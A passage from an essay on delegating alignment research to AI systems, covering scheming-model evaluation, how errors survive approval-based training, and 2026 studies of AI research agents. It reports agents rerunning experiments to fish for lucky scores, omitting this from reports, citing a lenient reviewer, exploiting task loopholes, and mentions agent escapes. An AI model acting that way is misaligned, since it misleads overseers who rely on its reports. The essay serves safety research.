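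He also expects commercial incentives to help, because companies that want to automate biology, engineering and AI development will have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* similarly argues that safety research is not drastically different from research in other fields, but grants that work on AI capabilities might be much easier to automate.

Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, by which he means work that neither experiments nor formal methods can help people judge when they need to. His main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates, where people have argued for a very long time and still disagree. Some early papers on debate between AI systems were also conceptual when they appeared, although researchers have since tested the idea.

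Carlsmith hopes that success with empirical research would make conceptual research easier to judge. Thousands of automated researchers could test methods of oversight and study how models behave on questions whose answers people can't check. They might, for example, train a system on easy physics problems, see whether it stays honest on harder ones that physicists can still check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on problems that nobody can check. This plan is sensible, but it could miss a system that has learned to give answers that look good to physicists. Such a system will do well on both the easy and the harder problems, as long as physicists judge them correctly, and may go wrong only on the problems they can't judge.

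Wentworth doubts that ordinary science is as easy to evaluate as Carlsmith's division suggests. When he looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers in the brain, he found one figure of about one millisecond and another of about ten. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. He concluded that one group had made a wrong assumption about what it was measuring. Scientists can test such an explanation once someone suggests it, so the example is still empirical in Carlsmith's sense. But a client who sees only a repeatable result may never suspect that it measures something else.

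### Questions on which experts disagree

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail how delegation could fail even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper is by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose debate. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. Each stage ends with an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy that model and use it to help assess its successor.

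A task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to say what makes something look like one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge, because training a system on people's approval will then teach it their mistakes.

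One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about the danger people care about. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then decide how much an experiment on one of these weaker models reveals about a stronger model that nobody trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about this even when they agree on every measurement. Debate would not settle the matter, because it still needs a human to judge the remaining questions correctly, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. On a question like this, a single judge may just be siding with some of the experts.

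Hardwig advised laypeople to suspend belief when experts disagree. A developer could follow this advice by not deploying the new model, but would then lose much of the speed that made delegation attractive.

Another task is adding up the evidence. Suppose a developer starts out thinking a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. An AI agent then produces ten papers with favourable results, each three times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, they raise the odds that the model isn't scheming to 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

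Suppose that all ten papers depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, the experiments are just as likely to come out well for a scheming model as for an honest one. A scheming model would then almost never produce ten good results unless the theory is wrong. The odds are therefore only about 10 to 1 in favor of honesty, which leaves a 1 in 11 chance that the model is scheming. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this. Even if every paper were correct given its assumptions, the overall conclusion would still be thousands of times too confident.

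Human researchers also share assumptions and publish errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI-generated errors could be harder to find. Agents built from the same model may all make the same mistake. They also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. They can produce more research than people have time to read, and may eventually use concepts that people don't understand.

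Training on human approval also changes which errors are left. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a body of research, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The research is much better, with only 28 errors left, but reviewers would catch just 8 of them. The share they miss has risen from 20% to about 71%. A reviewer who judged the work by the number of errors found would think errors had fallen tenfold, when they had fallen less than fourfold.

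Science has usually survived such mistakes because later work corrected them. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. An 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea, which had harmed nobody. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because an overly optimistic developer may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This seems right about the worst failures. Developers do learn from smaller ones, such as the escapes of AI agents in 2026, but those lessons may not apply once people can no longer contain the models.

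The paper is less convincing as a case against all delegation. It compares AI-generated research with human research, but humans may not be able to do enough of it in time. Most of its recommendations are ways to delegate more safely. One is to have a team hide errors in a collection of papers and see how many another team can find with AI help. Another is to test agents on research problems that people have already solved but the agents have not seen. Two groups published tests much like this later in the year.

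### What AI researchers produced in 2026

Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a new way to train AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access, and they had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper that introduced that technique.

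On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. Fable's method produced no improvement.

A client who read only the agents' reports would have had a different impression. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score on average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own.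 Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both.

Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They discovered it because they had the agents' working notes and knew enough to see what the extra runs were for. They concluded that a human would have to check all such work carefully, even though the task had a number to improve, which Carlsmith considers the easiest kind to evaluate. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes another task of this kind, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. As the title indicates, Fable excelled both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in its rules.

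The training data for newer models probably included the human technique, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique without citing its source.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research tasks with no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would grade a conference submission.

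They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers, but their scientific judgment was poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

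Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The contrast with Epoch's test suggests that overstated results are not inevitable, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

The agents also had AI reviewers, and the reviews are some of the best evidence on whether judging research is easier than doing it. The agent working on tables tried six signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap", and the agent's own AI reviewer had made the same objection. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments,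 and in their final reports they cited a more lenient outside reviewer that had liked their early drafts.

So the AI systems were better at finding faults than at avoiding them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have looked just as capable. The AI reviews also mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and a client could have confirmed every objection without learning which were fatal. The original researchers did know, because they had spent months on the same questions.

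Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But developers have since released stronger models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. It would be unwise to assume that AI systems will keep making mistakes that their human clients can spot.

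The measurable work may well improve first. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another METR report, which estimates that since October 2025 AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half (with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. If conceptual safety research does not speed up as much, developers will have stronger systems to assess and less time to learn how to assess them.

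Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to get better at it themselves, particularly at the problems they expect only from systems smarter than people. He admits that nobody is likely to get very good at this beforehand, because no such system exists yet to practise on. But a developer who has worked on those problems has at least some chance of noticing what an AI system's safety report leaves out.
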